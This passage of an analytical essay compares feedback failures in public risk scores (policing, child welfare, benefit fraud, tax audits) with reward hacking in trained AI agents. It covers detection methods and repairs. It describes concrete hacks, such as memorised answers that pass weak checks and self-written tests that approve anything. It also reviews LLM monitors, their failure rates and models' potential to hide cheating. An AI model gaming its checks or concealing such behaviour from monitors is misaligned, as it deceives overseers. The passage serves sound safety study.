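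The obvious repair, asking for a separate forecast for each possible action and choosing the action with the best one, gives the forecaster a reason to mislead. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, one action leads to a good outcome half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it forecasts honestly, the decision maker picks the better action and the score averages −0.69. If it claims that the better action works only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

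Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and pay each the difference between its own score and the others' average:

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a)$$

Here $a$ is the chosen action, $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes under it, $p_{i,a}$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction and $s$ is an ordinary proper score. If somebody steers the decision towards a more predictable action, the scores of equally accurate forecasters rise by the same amount, so the differences between them stay at zero. Suppose the decision maker also uses the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates how good the better action is and the other is honest, the decision maker still chooses the better action, and the first forecaster scores 0.22 less on average than the honest one.

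Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action, provided that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. No symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form can guarantee this, so the right incentive is unlikely to appear by chance. In a small simulated task, Hudson trained models with the influence term deliberately left in. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results levelled off. Zero-sum scoring improved both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results, and it also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

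### The three tests applied

Krueger's distinction between present and revealed incentives roughly matches the difference between the second and third tests set out at the start. The table applies all three.

| | Does the measure differ from the aim? | Can the system influence the measure? | Does training or selection favour that influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Yes. Police records miss crime, and miss drug offences far more than car theft. | Yes in simulations, for offences that officers discover. The Los Angeles trials did not test for it. | Not in fitting. The formula takes past records as given, wherever patrols went. |
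| Child welfare | Yes. A removal is the agency's own decision, which can be wrong. | Probably. Showing scores to supervisors raised foster placements of the highest-risk children in one county. | Not in fitting. Allegheny trained its first two versions only on calls from before the launch. |
| Benefit fraud | Yes. A refused payment or a corrected claim stands in for fraud. | Yes, if the next model learns from claims that the last one selected. | Not in fitting. Each refit compares candidate models on the same checked claims, so none can gain by leaving a claim unchecked. |
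| Reward-hacking agent | Yes. Points stand in for finishing the race. | Yes. The boat's steering determines which targets it hits. | Yes. Every update makes the steering that earned points more likely. |

The public systems clearly pass the first test and pass the second with varying certainty, but none passes the third through fitting alone. More optimisation should therefore affect the two failures differently. Training an agent harder on a flawed reward gives it more chances to find the flaw. Fitting a risk score more closely to the same records makes it better at reproducing them, including any distortion they already contain. The distortion also doesn't tend in any particular direction. In the invented benefits office, chance features of the early data largely determined which wrong guesses survived.

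### Goodhart's law and two other views

One objection is that the third test makes too much of a technicality. In both cases people rely on a proxy that stops tracking the aim, and Goodhart's law describes both. Amodei and colleagues came close to this view when they listed feedback loops among the causes of reward hacking. The view usefully directs attention to the proxy, which is the easiest part for an outsider to check.

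Kehrenberg and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law covers part of performative prediction. They imagine a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home helps predict a student's success, which could affect a university admission. But they reject the idea that the whole field repackages the law, because their traffic example involves no deliberate manipulation.

Their reply works better against the popular version of Goodhart's law, which they quote, than against Goodhart's own. His version requires only that a policy change behaviour. The banks whose behaviour made the Bank of England's equation fail in the 1970s were competing for deposits, not trying to fool anybody. A better reason to resist the label is that some performative failures involve no bad proxy. The employment office forecasts and measures the same thing, long-term unemployment, and its forecast turns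 out exactly right. The forecast has made people worse off, but the measure still tracks long-term unemployment as well as it did before.

Who does the manipulating also differs. In Goodhart-style gaming, the people being scored manipulate the measure. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses Goodhart's law in this sense, with the example of a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the score would have given them less reason to look after their kidneys, and this was one reason the proposal failed. In reward hacking, the trained system exploits the measure. A runaway patrol loop can develop without the residents or the software manipulating anything.

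Wang and colleagues treat gaming as only one of seven objections to predictive optimisation, which they define as machine learning that predicts future outcomes for individuals and helps decide what happens to them. They see using predictions to make decisions at all as the more basic fault. They drew 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight, including the Allegheny tool. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case.

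Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a pupil is very likely to leave a school because the family is moving to another city, help from the school is wasted. Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely. In a hospital example, an algorithm correctly learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because hospitals were already sending them to intensive care, so a hospital that gave them less intensive care because of this prediction would endanger them.

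Wang and colleagues' argument about the gap between prediction and decision is persuasive about where much of the harm comes from, and it explains how a model can do damage without a feedback loop or a hidden incentive. But it has two weaknesses as an account of what the failures have in common. It excludes PredPol, because PredPol makes decisions about places rather than individuals, yet simulated patrol loops are among the clearest examples of feedback. The larger weakness is that reinforcement learning already learns from the effects of actions, which Wang and colleagues find missing from prediction. The boat's training, for example, measured how many points each way of steering earned. If an agency stopped predicting removals and started choosing whatever action produced the best removal statistics, it would close the gap between prediction and decision but move closer to reward hacking.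 Wang and colleagues' separate objection about poor proxies would then matter more.

### Agencies and vendors as the outer loop

The strongest objection to drawing a line at the third test is that the incentive can come from choosing models rather than fitting them. Fitting may ignore a model's influence on its own results, but people decide which models to buy, renew and replace. If they keep the ones with high hit rates, they select models much as population-based training does. Hudson lists economic competition as one way forecasters could come to manipulate outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction can be written as a reinforcement learning problem in which each action is the deployment of a model and the reward depends on the resulting error. In a government system, the learning agent in that problem is the agency that deploys the models.

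*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such selection could go wrong in medicine. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model to pick the patients likely to survive longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

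In an invented example, the two groups are equally large and everyone used to get treatment. Six-month survival was 60 percent for slow tumours and 50 percent for fast ones. When patients with fast tumours no longer get treatment, their survival drops to 20 percent, and overall survival falls from 55 to 40 percent. The model's accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranks a survivor above a patient who died (counting ties as half), rises from 0.55 to 0.71, so a committee that judged the model by its accuracy in use would see an improvement.

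The reverse also happens. When help for high-risk people succeeds, the model's accuracy falls, as it would have in Wisconsin. An agency that drops models whose accuracy falls might drop the ones that do the most good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy that treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations suggest that the results don't require extreme treatment effects.

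Whether selection favours harmful influence in public agencies depends on the measure they use to choose between tools. Suppose a county tries two child welfare tools that rank families equally well, but investigators find one more convincing and judge homes more harshly when it flags them. That tool's predictions of removal will come true more often, so a county that compares hit rates will keep it. This case would pass the third test. Comparisons can also mislead when outcomes are known only for some cases, a problem called selective labels. A bank that judged lending models only by the loans each one approved could prefer a model that wrongly refused most applicants, because it would never learn that those applicants would have repaid.

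Choosing models by hit rate can also repair a loop. The benefits office that kept checking type A claims found fraud in 10 percent of them. If it tried a rival model that chose type B claims, it would find fraud in 12 percent and switch. The office could not learn this by retraining on the old model's checks, but it could by comparing the two models in the field. The outer loop is therefore no more inherently corrupting than reinforcement learning. It strengthens whatever raises the hit rate, and a rate based on fraud found by officials who don't see the score is harder to inflate than one based on removals by investigators who do.

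There is little evidence that real agencies select in the harmful way, by favouring a model because it has improved its own results. Accuracy in use does affect which products survive. Wang and colleagues report that many systems closed after researchers or journalists revealed how they performed in practice. Epic, an American health software company, had claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool. A 2021 study put it at 0.63, and after further press coverage Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version. But in these cases buyers and vendors gave up on models because they did badly. The studies of Los Angeles, Allegheny County, Rotterdam and Universal Credit don't document the harmful kind of selection either. DWP does retrain its advances model when performance falls, which is a kind of selection, though its staff make their decisions without seeing the score.

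Scale also counts against the objection. In the game against a past self, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that the outer loop produced the unwanted behaviour only with a large enough population and short intervals. A county that compares two or three tools once every few years is a very weak version of that outer loop. It could still pick the wrong tool in a single comparison, but it could choose only among existing differences, with little chance to build on them over repeated rounds. A vendor that tried many versions across its customers and kept the best-performing ones every month would be much closer to the experiment.

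## Which methods of detection carry over

In both fields, once a fault has shaped a set of records, checking the system against those records tends to make its faulty outputs look correct. A county that keeps the child welfare tool with the best hit rate, for example, can't tell from that rate whether the tool predicts better or sways investigators more. Good calibration doesn't rule out a fault either, since Perdomo proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated on outcomes it has influenced and still have almost the largest possible error.

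DWP's fairness check on its model for Universal Credit advances showed that the model flagged too many older people. But the check's refusal figures cover only flagged requests, so it can't show whether the model misses fraud in some group. Finding such faults requires information that the system did not help to produce.

### Checking cases at random

The simplest source is a set of cases chosen without regard to the score. Suppose the invented benefits office, which had stopped checking type B claims, uses 40 of its 200 yearly checks on claims picked at random. About 20 of these will be type B, and the office should find 2.4 frauds among them on average, while its model predicts 0.8. One year's results could easily be luck, but over five years the office should find about 12 frauds where the model predicts 4, and the model's mistake would be easy to see.

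DWP runs a national version of this every year. A specialist team randomly selects claims in payment, gathers what government systems hold about each one, and interviews the claimant, usually by phone. For the 2025/26 estimates, the team reviewed 13,043 claims, about one in 2,000, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The sample includes previously undetected fraud, whereas figures from investigations cover only the cases chosen for investigation.

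DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that the department overpaid 3.2 percent of all benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, and 8.5 percent of Universal Credit spending. It paid the wrong amount on 24 of every 100 Universal Credit claims. Officials told MPs that staff were finding an error in about 28 percent of the department's Targeted Case Reviews, which is only slightly higher than the 24 percent found in claims drawn at random. This comparison is possible only because of the random sample, and it is rough because the periods differ and the two teams may not count errors in the same way.

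Random samples are better at measuring a whole system than its parts. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell by one percentage point in a year, worth about £800 million, but DWP could not distinguish the fall from chance. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute about 200 claims to the Universal Credit sample. If 20% of those were overpaid, the margin of error would be between five and six percentage points either way.

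The department's own staff also decide what counts as fraud. For the statistics, suspicion is enough. If a claimant doesn't supply the requested evidence and the claim ends, the department assumes fraud, then reviews the case after four months. A change in how it treats people who later reclaim lowered its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024/25 by £130 million. An outside auditor can dispute such choices. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) objects that the department sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits, even though its own records show that income. Failing to count such income led to an estimated £62 million of overpayments in the benefits measured that year.

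The team drops a claim from the sample if the department has recently acted on it or plans to, and for Universal Credit this can include a review by another part of the department. It dropped 426 Universal Credit claims for this reason, about 9 percent of those drawn. So if a model chooses which claims get reviewed, some of those claims will be missing from the benchmark that could test it. The effect is probably small today, but it would grow with the number of reviews. The sample also doesn't cover advances, so the department has to check its advances model against a separate control group of random requests.

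The US tax authority, the IRS, has a similar programme. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) contrasts the agency's operational audits, which favour returns with a high risk score, with its research audits of a random sample. The research sample contained about 15,000 returns a year and was shrinking. The IRS draws it at random within groups of returns and weights the groups so that the sample represents all filers.

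Examiners miss some underreported tax even in random audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the IRS adjusts the audit results for differences in examiners' skill and experience. The adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so almost half of the final figure is an estimate of what examiners missed. The IRS had not studied why they missed so much. Random selection removes bias from the choice of returns, but an examiner who can't recognise a scheme will still overlook it.

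The results also arrive late. The IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022. It has since begun using AI to choose returns for the research sample. Statisticians can correct for the unequal chances of selection this creates if they know what the chances were, but GAO found that the documentation of the selection models was incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that by March 2026, staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools, including those for choosing audits.

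Some faults stay hidden because nobody recorded the characteristic that would reveal them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS doesn't use race to select audits and doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers had to infer it statistically. DWP has a milder form of the problem. Too few of the applicants flagged by its advances model had answered the optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could check.

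Random checks are easy to apply to trained agents and cost much less than they do in government. Reviewers can read a random selection of an agent's runs, including those with unremarkable scores. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2 percent of the worked examples contained cheating. Someone who carefully read 250 of the more than 15,000 examples, chosen at random, would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

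### Outcomes the system can't change

A second approach is to judge the system's own cases by a different record. In victimisation surveys, researchers ask a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. Sending more officers to a neighbourhood can change the answers only by changing how much crime happens there or how people remember it. If police records of crime rise in a neighbourhood while the survey results stay flat, the increase is probably due to more recording rather than more crime.

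The surveys can't check a forecast for one city block, because few blocks would have even a handful of respondents. Drug possession has no victim to interview, so measuring it requires another source, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used.

Hospital records served the same purpose for Grimon and Mills in Colorado, but such records can lose their independence. A caseworker who visits a family may send the child to a doctor, and the visit then appears in the data as a sign of harm. The second of the three tests, whether the system can influence the measure, therefore has to be applied to outside records too. For benefit fraud there is usually no outside record, so detection has to rely more on random checks.

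Researchers who study agents can build the independent record themselves, in the form of hidden tests. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained language models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and deliberately left a loophole in the reward:

$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{program compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes full tests or passes weak check}]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. A program that compiles earns 3.5 points whether it solves the problem or only passes the weak check. The full tests, typically dozens per problem, can distinguish the two cases. In one version, the weak check consists of examples printed in the instructions. For a problem about colouring a grid, a model wrote a program that returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

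In the other version, the instructions mention a test function but don't show it, which lets the model write its own. Hidden tests don't catch every case of hacking here, because a model sometimes solves the problem correctly and also writes a test that would approve almost anything. Deng and colleagues therefore ran the model's test on a dummy program that always returns zero, and counted a pass as hacking even if the real solution worked.

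Gao and colleagues also compared the proxy with a better measure, which let them find the point at which further optimisation made answers worse. An agency can do the same only as far as it can find a better measure. It could plant invented claims with known answers and see whether the model flags them, but that would test only for kinds of fraud that someone had already thought of. The agency also has to keep the better measure out of training and managers' targets. If a county started choosing its tools by hospital visits, for example, those visits would become another proxy.

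### Monitoring a model whose use alters the outcome

Statisticians in medicine have worked on a harder case, in which no independent outcome exists and using the model keeps changing the only outcome available. If a hospital phones patients at high risk of readmission and the calls work, its model's predictions will fail. Fybish and Susnjak review several ways to distinguish this kind of failure from that of a model that is out of date.

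The most direct method is a hold-out set, a group of people whom staff treat without using the model. Their outcomes show what happens without its influence. The control group in Colorado was a temporary hold-out, and the silent tests in Los Angeles worked the same way. The ethical objection is that someone in the group may go without help that the model would have prompted. This objection is strong for a proven treatment but weaker for a warning system like Wisconsin's, where nobody had shown that the warnings helped.

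Other methods use data that the model has already affected. One is to track accuracy within groups instead of overall. Suppose 30 percent of high-risk patients used to return to hospital, and only 15 percent do now that staff call them. The model appears to overestimate risk. But if 30 percent still return among the patients staff couldn't reach, its predictions were right and the calls are working. As with Coston and colleagues' method, this reasoning fails if the patients who don't answer the phone differ from the rest in ways the data don't show.

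A third method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, aims to determine whether the model or something external caused a change in the data. It requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose. A music service could do that, but it would be hard to defend a child protection agency that knowingly gave a family the wrong score.

Hold-outs transfer well to agents. A developer can run an earlier version and the new one on the same tasks, whereas a hold-out in medicine may leave some patients untreated. In the case of ChatGPT's recurring goblins, training a model without the earlier models' answers would show how much of the habit came from those answers. Drift alarms are much less useful, because reinforcement learning is supposed to change what an agent does and therefore what situations it meets. The boat's surroundings would also have changed if it had learned to race properly.

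### Reading what the agent did

Agents built on language models leave a transcript of their actions, often with written reasoning, and another language model can monitor it for signs of cheating. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows, into a common benchmark for such monitors. Its accuracy figures come from 5,021 responses in six of those datasets. Each monitor received a task and a response and estimated the probability that the response was reward hacking.

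The best of six monitors, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a 96.2 percent chance of ranking a hacked response above a clean one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did almost as well on this measure and classified 93.4 percent of responses correctly. GPT-5 Nano classified 75.3 percent correctly and wrongly flagged more than a third of clean responses.

Monitors were less accurate than these averages on long transcripts of agents using tools, where monitors matter most. Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain such transcripts. The four strongest monitors tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 96.1 to 80.2 percent. Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including length, type of cheating and how people labelled them. They also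 left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), which excludes some of the longest work.

Small changes in set-up mattered about as much as the choice of monitor. Removing the agent's reasoning raised a small Qwen model's ranking score from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of responses. Training a monitor on five datasets and testing it on the sixth improved the results for five of the six, but the score on School of Reward Hacks dropped from 0.869 to 0.729. A developer can't assume that a monitor that does well on known kinds of cheating will recognise a new kind.

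False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than on a benchmark with many hacked examples, because cheating is rarer. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on its broad set of software tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of cheating and, like Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on the benchmark, wrongly flags 2.2 percent of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 63 of 70 cheats and raise 218 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms would be wrong. The monitor would still save a reviewer a lot of work, since they could read 281 flagged runs instead of all 10,000. Penalizing flagged runs automatically would be less safe, and Deng and colleagues note that models may learn to hide their cheating if developers build a monitor into the training reward.

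None of this carries over to a risk score. The advances model outputs a probability of fraud, with no plan or reasoning for a monitor to read. Auditors can inspect a model's weights, as the ACLU's did for the Allegheny tool, and learn how much each characteristic adds to the score. But a feedback loop distorts the records behind those weights. The same weights could result from families who were dangerous or from investigators who judged them harshly, and inspecting the weights won't show which.

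The people who use the score do leave records, such as the meeting transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues produced. A language model could search case notes for signs that a score had changed a decision. But this would monitor the caseworkers, who might write differently once they knew.

### Forecasting when hacking will begin

All the methods so far look for a fault after it has appeared. Krueger and colleagues' experiments test whether a training procedure will reveal a hidden incentive at all, and Deng and colleagues go on to predict how soon hacking will take over. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. Their simulator doesn't train a model. It tracks the probability that the model will solve, hack or fail each problem:

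1. The researchers estimate these probabilities from the model's attempts before training.
2. The simulator follows the planned training recipe, which fixes the order of problems and the number of attempts at each, and draws imaginary attempts at those probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from earlier, smaller training runs.
4. It repeats this to the end of training, and runs the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

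In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ the attempts drawn at that step. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on each problem, with $\odot$ meaning that each entry is multiplied separately. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including hacks that spread from one problem to others. The results are then rescaled so that the probabilities for each problem sum to one.

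The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset times for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the typical onset time were off by 11.3 percent. Predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5 percent, because onset times can vary widely between runs of the same recipe and five is a small sample.

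How often a model hacked before training was a poor predictor of when onset would come. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Letting the model make more attempts at each problem could bring onset forward, presumably because the model was more likely to find the loophole by chance. Putting easy problems first also tended to bring onset forward. When the researchers used the simulator to choose the order of problems, onset in real training came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings.

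The forecasts cover two known loopholes, both in programming tasks, and only hacking that the researchers' tests could already detect. The simulator would not include a loophole that nobody has noticed. Half of all attempts is also a late point at which to raise an alarm if even a few hacks would do harm.

Agencies can't copy the method because it depends on repetition. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs, which took an average of about 28 hours each on one graphics processor. They could start each run from the same model and change one setting. An agency can't rerun a city's history or return a family to the time before an investigator called. The trial in Colorado had to compare different families instead, and the effects it measured were barely distinguishable from chance even with thousands of children. Researchers can run a simulated city as often as they like, but its assumptions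 haven't been tested against any set of real runs.

The advantage is smaller for agents acting in the real world, because running an agent again doesn't undo an email it sent or a break-in to a company's servers.

| Method | What it needs | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks, whatever the score | Thorough checks by people who can recognise the fault | Yes. Reviewers can read a random selection of an agent's runs. |
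| Victimisation surveys, hospital records | A record that the system can't influence | Yes. Hidden tests do the same job for agents. |
| Hold-out sets | Cases handled without the model | Yes, and more cheaply. Developers can run old and new versions side by side. |
| Accuracy within groups | Comparable cases with and without intervention | Partly. Re-running the agent usually gives a cleaner comparison. |
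| Performative drift detection | Some deliberately wrong predictions | Poorly. Successful training also changes an agent's data. |
| Hidden tests | Known right answers, kept out of training | Only where an agency has an independent outcome. |
| Transcript monitors | A record of actions or reasoning | Not to the score itself. Caseworkers' notes are the nearest equivalent. |
| Forecasts of onset | Many repeated runs and a way to detect the fault | Not at present. Agencies can't repeat history, and simulations rest on assumed effects. |

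## Which repairs carry over

A benefits office can use random checks to find a type of fraud that its model overlooks, and a developer can use hidden tests to find that an agent cheats, but neither method removes the fault. Removing it requires changing the data, the objective, how strongly training optimizes the objective, or the rules for using the system. A repair for one kind of failure tends to work on the other only if both failures involve the part it changes.

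### Giving rare visits more weight

In the runaway patrol loop, an area fills the records partly because officers go there often. The urn correction dealt with this by discarding incidents. Inverse-probability weighting keeps every incident but divides it by the chance that an officer was there to find it. Suppose an officer spends 90 percent of 1,000 days in area A and 10 percent in area B, which has slightly more crime:

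| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a crime on a day's patrol | 10% | 12% |
| Days of patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 12 |
| Weight for each crime | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 120 |

The raw counts make A look 7.5 times as bad as B. The weighted totals match the true rates, and would match them on average under any other split of patrols, so the last patrol plan does not bias the next one.

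The drawback is noise, because counting each crime found in B as ten also multiplies the effect of luck by ten. The weighted total for B has a standard error of about 32, compared with 10 for A, so the officer can't tell which area is worse. If B got only 1 percent of patrols, its standard error would exceed 100. If it got none, there would be no recorded crimes to weight. An agency therefore has to deliberately visit some places or check some claims that its model would not choose, and record the probability of each choice.

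Exploration can have the opposite effect on an agent. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, extra attempts at each problem could make reward hacking start earlier. The benefits office lacked information about the claims it ignored, whereas the boat had plenty of information about the lagoon but was rewarded for the wrong thing, the points it earned there. Weighting can't fix a wrong measure of success, because it only corrects for which cases a system has seen.

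### Tax audits that also measure

The IRS keeps its random research audits separate from its audits of risky returns. Peter Henderson and colleagues, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Their method works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much unreported tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
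3. It draws a bin at random, with better odds for riskier bins, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
4. It uses the known chance of each selection to estimate the average for all taxpayers.

The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, r_i / p_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

where $S$ is the set of audited returns, $r_i$ is the tax adjustment from auditing return $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that the method would select that return, and $w_i$ reflects how many taxpayers the return represents. The sum on the bottom covers all returns, audited or not.

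The researchers replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Each year a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. The choices in the first two years were random.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
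| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random choices | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws from risk bins | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The bin method found more than three times as much tax as random choice, with almost no bias, but any single estimate could be far off. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the mixed method in the third row. Unbiased errors tend to cancel out over the years, though, while a bias of 6 percent stays. Henderson and colleagues also consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they come without a guarantee against bias.

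Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, although its lead over the other two risk-based methods was within the margin of error. This is evidence that selective labels don't always do serious damage. The method learned mostly from its own choices, as the invented benefits office did, yet it didn't get stuck. The researchers suggest that model errors and yearly changes in the returns made it explore by accident, and they warn that such accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population.

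More than half of the random audits found less than $200, so they mostly burdened people who had done little or nothing wrong. That burden may be tolerable for tax audits, but the harm from randomizing child removals is not. To learn what would have happened to removed children at home, a county would have to randomly leave some children in homes where investigators thought they were in danger. To learn what removal would have done to the children it left at home, it would have to take some from homes it considered safe. Either way, it would knowingly risk serious harm to a child to improve a dataset. The results would not fix the label either, because a randomly decided removal carries no information about the home.

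Agencies can randomise milder steps, such as whether staff see a score, as the trials in Colorado and Northampton County did. A county could also visit randomly selected borderline families, though even an unnecessary visit can raise a family's later scores.

### A better label or a repaired reward

Both kinds of failure start from a measure that differs from the aim, so in principle a better measure helps with both. The choice of measure also affects who bears the burden. In the tax experiment, the reward was money recovered, and the methods that recovered more tended to pick taxpayers with higher incomes. An agency that rewarded finding any error, however small, might well audit different people.

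Developers can edit a learned reward directly. For *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound and one flawed. For questions on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, and a language model then introduced a flaw, such as a fake authority, while keeping the length similar. On the test pairs, eight publicly available reward models preferred the sound answer 68 to 84 percent of the time. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one of them preferred the sound answer only 21 percent of the time.

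The repair relies on the last step of such a model, which is a weighted sum. The network turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, and the reward is $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The researchers took pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference in $h$ between the two answers. That gave a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They repeated this for three or four types of flaw and then removed those directions from the weights:

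$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the unwanted directions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose a model gives two points for each unit of accuracy and one for each unit of confident tone, and tone is the unwanted direction. With $\alpha = 1$, tone no longer affects the score. With $\alpha = 1.25$, each unit of tone lowers the score by a quarter of a point. The researchers chose a strength above 1 for all eight models, so every edited model penalises the unwanted features it used to reward.

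On the targeted flaws, the share of cases in which the models preferred the sound answer rose from 62 to 86 percent, averaged across the individual results. The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points, slightly less than these results imply. Retraining the reward models on the same examples brought the share to only about 70 percent. On other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

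Liu and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited rewards. That is the harder test, because in earlier experiments a model overoptimised each corrected proxy again within 200 steps. *IR³* (2026) proposes a related repair for use during training. It splits the reward into a clean part and a hacked part, and one version automatically raises the penalty on the hacked part whenever hacking exceeds a set limit.

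An agency could edit a risk score in the same way if the score is a weighted sum. The ACLU's auditors made a cruder change when they refitted the Allegheny model without juvenile probation data. The method in *HARVE* also requires pairs in which someone knows the better answer. The lawyers knew which legal answer was sound, but a county comparing two families' files seldom knows which child was in more danger.

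### Two penalties that look alike

Developers seldom train a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, here with $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

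An agency can also add a penalty when it retrains a risk score:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] + \frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Each formula combines a measure of success with a charge for moving too far from some fixed point. They protect against different things, though.

The reference penalty protects against errors in the reward, which are more likely to matter when answers differ greatly from those the reward model was trained on. This protection depends on a reference that rarely cheats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. If the reference cheats on one answer in 1,000, keeping the KL divergence below 0.37 limits cheating to about 10 percent, but a limit of 7 would allow a model that cheats every time.

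*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the situations that two policies lead to, where the usual penalty compares their choice of action in each situation. The difference matters for an agent like the boat, since one slightly different turn could put it in the lagoon for the rest of the race. In all the benchmark environments, this version gave better results on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on that work, gives the strength of the penalty as

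$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy reward and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward while the reference policy is in use. A correlation of 0.6 calls for a strength of $0.8\sigma$, and a correlation of 0.9 for about $0.44\sigma$. An agency could estimate $r$ for its own proxy by thoroughly checking a random sample of cases, which makes this the most transferable part of the idea.

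Regularised retraining, which adds a term to the error measure, protects against overreaction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's response to the model is weak enough relative to the curvature of the error measure, and the added term increases that curvature. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) illustrates the problem with a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. In an example with invented numbers, people would watch a video for 10 minutes without any promotion, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes because the platform promotes the video more. Without regularisation, retraining moves the prediction from 0 to 10, then 25, then 47.5, and it keeps growing.

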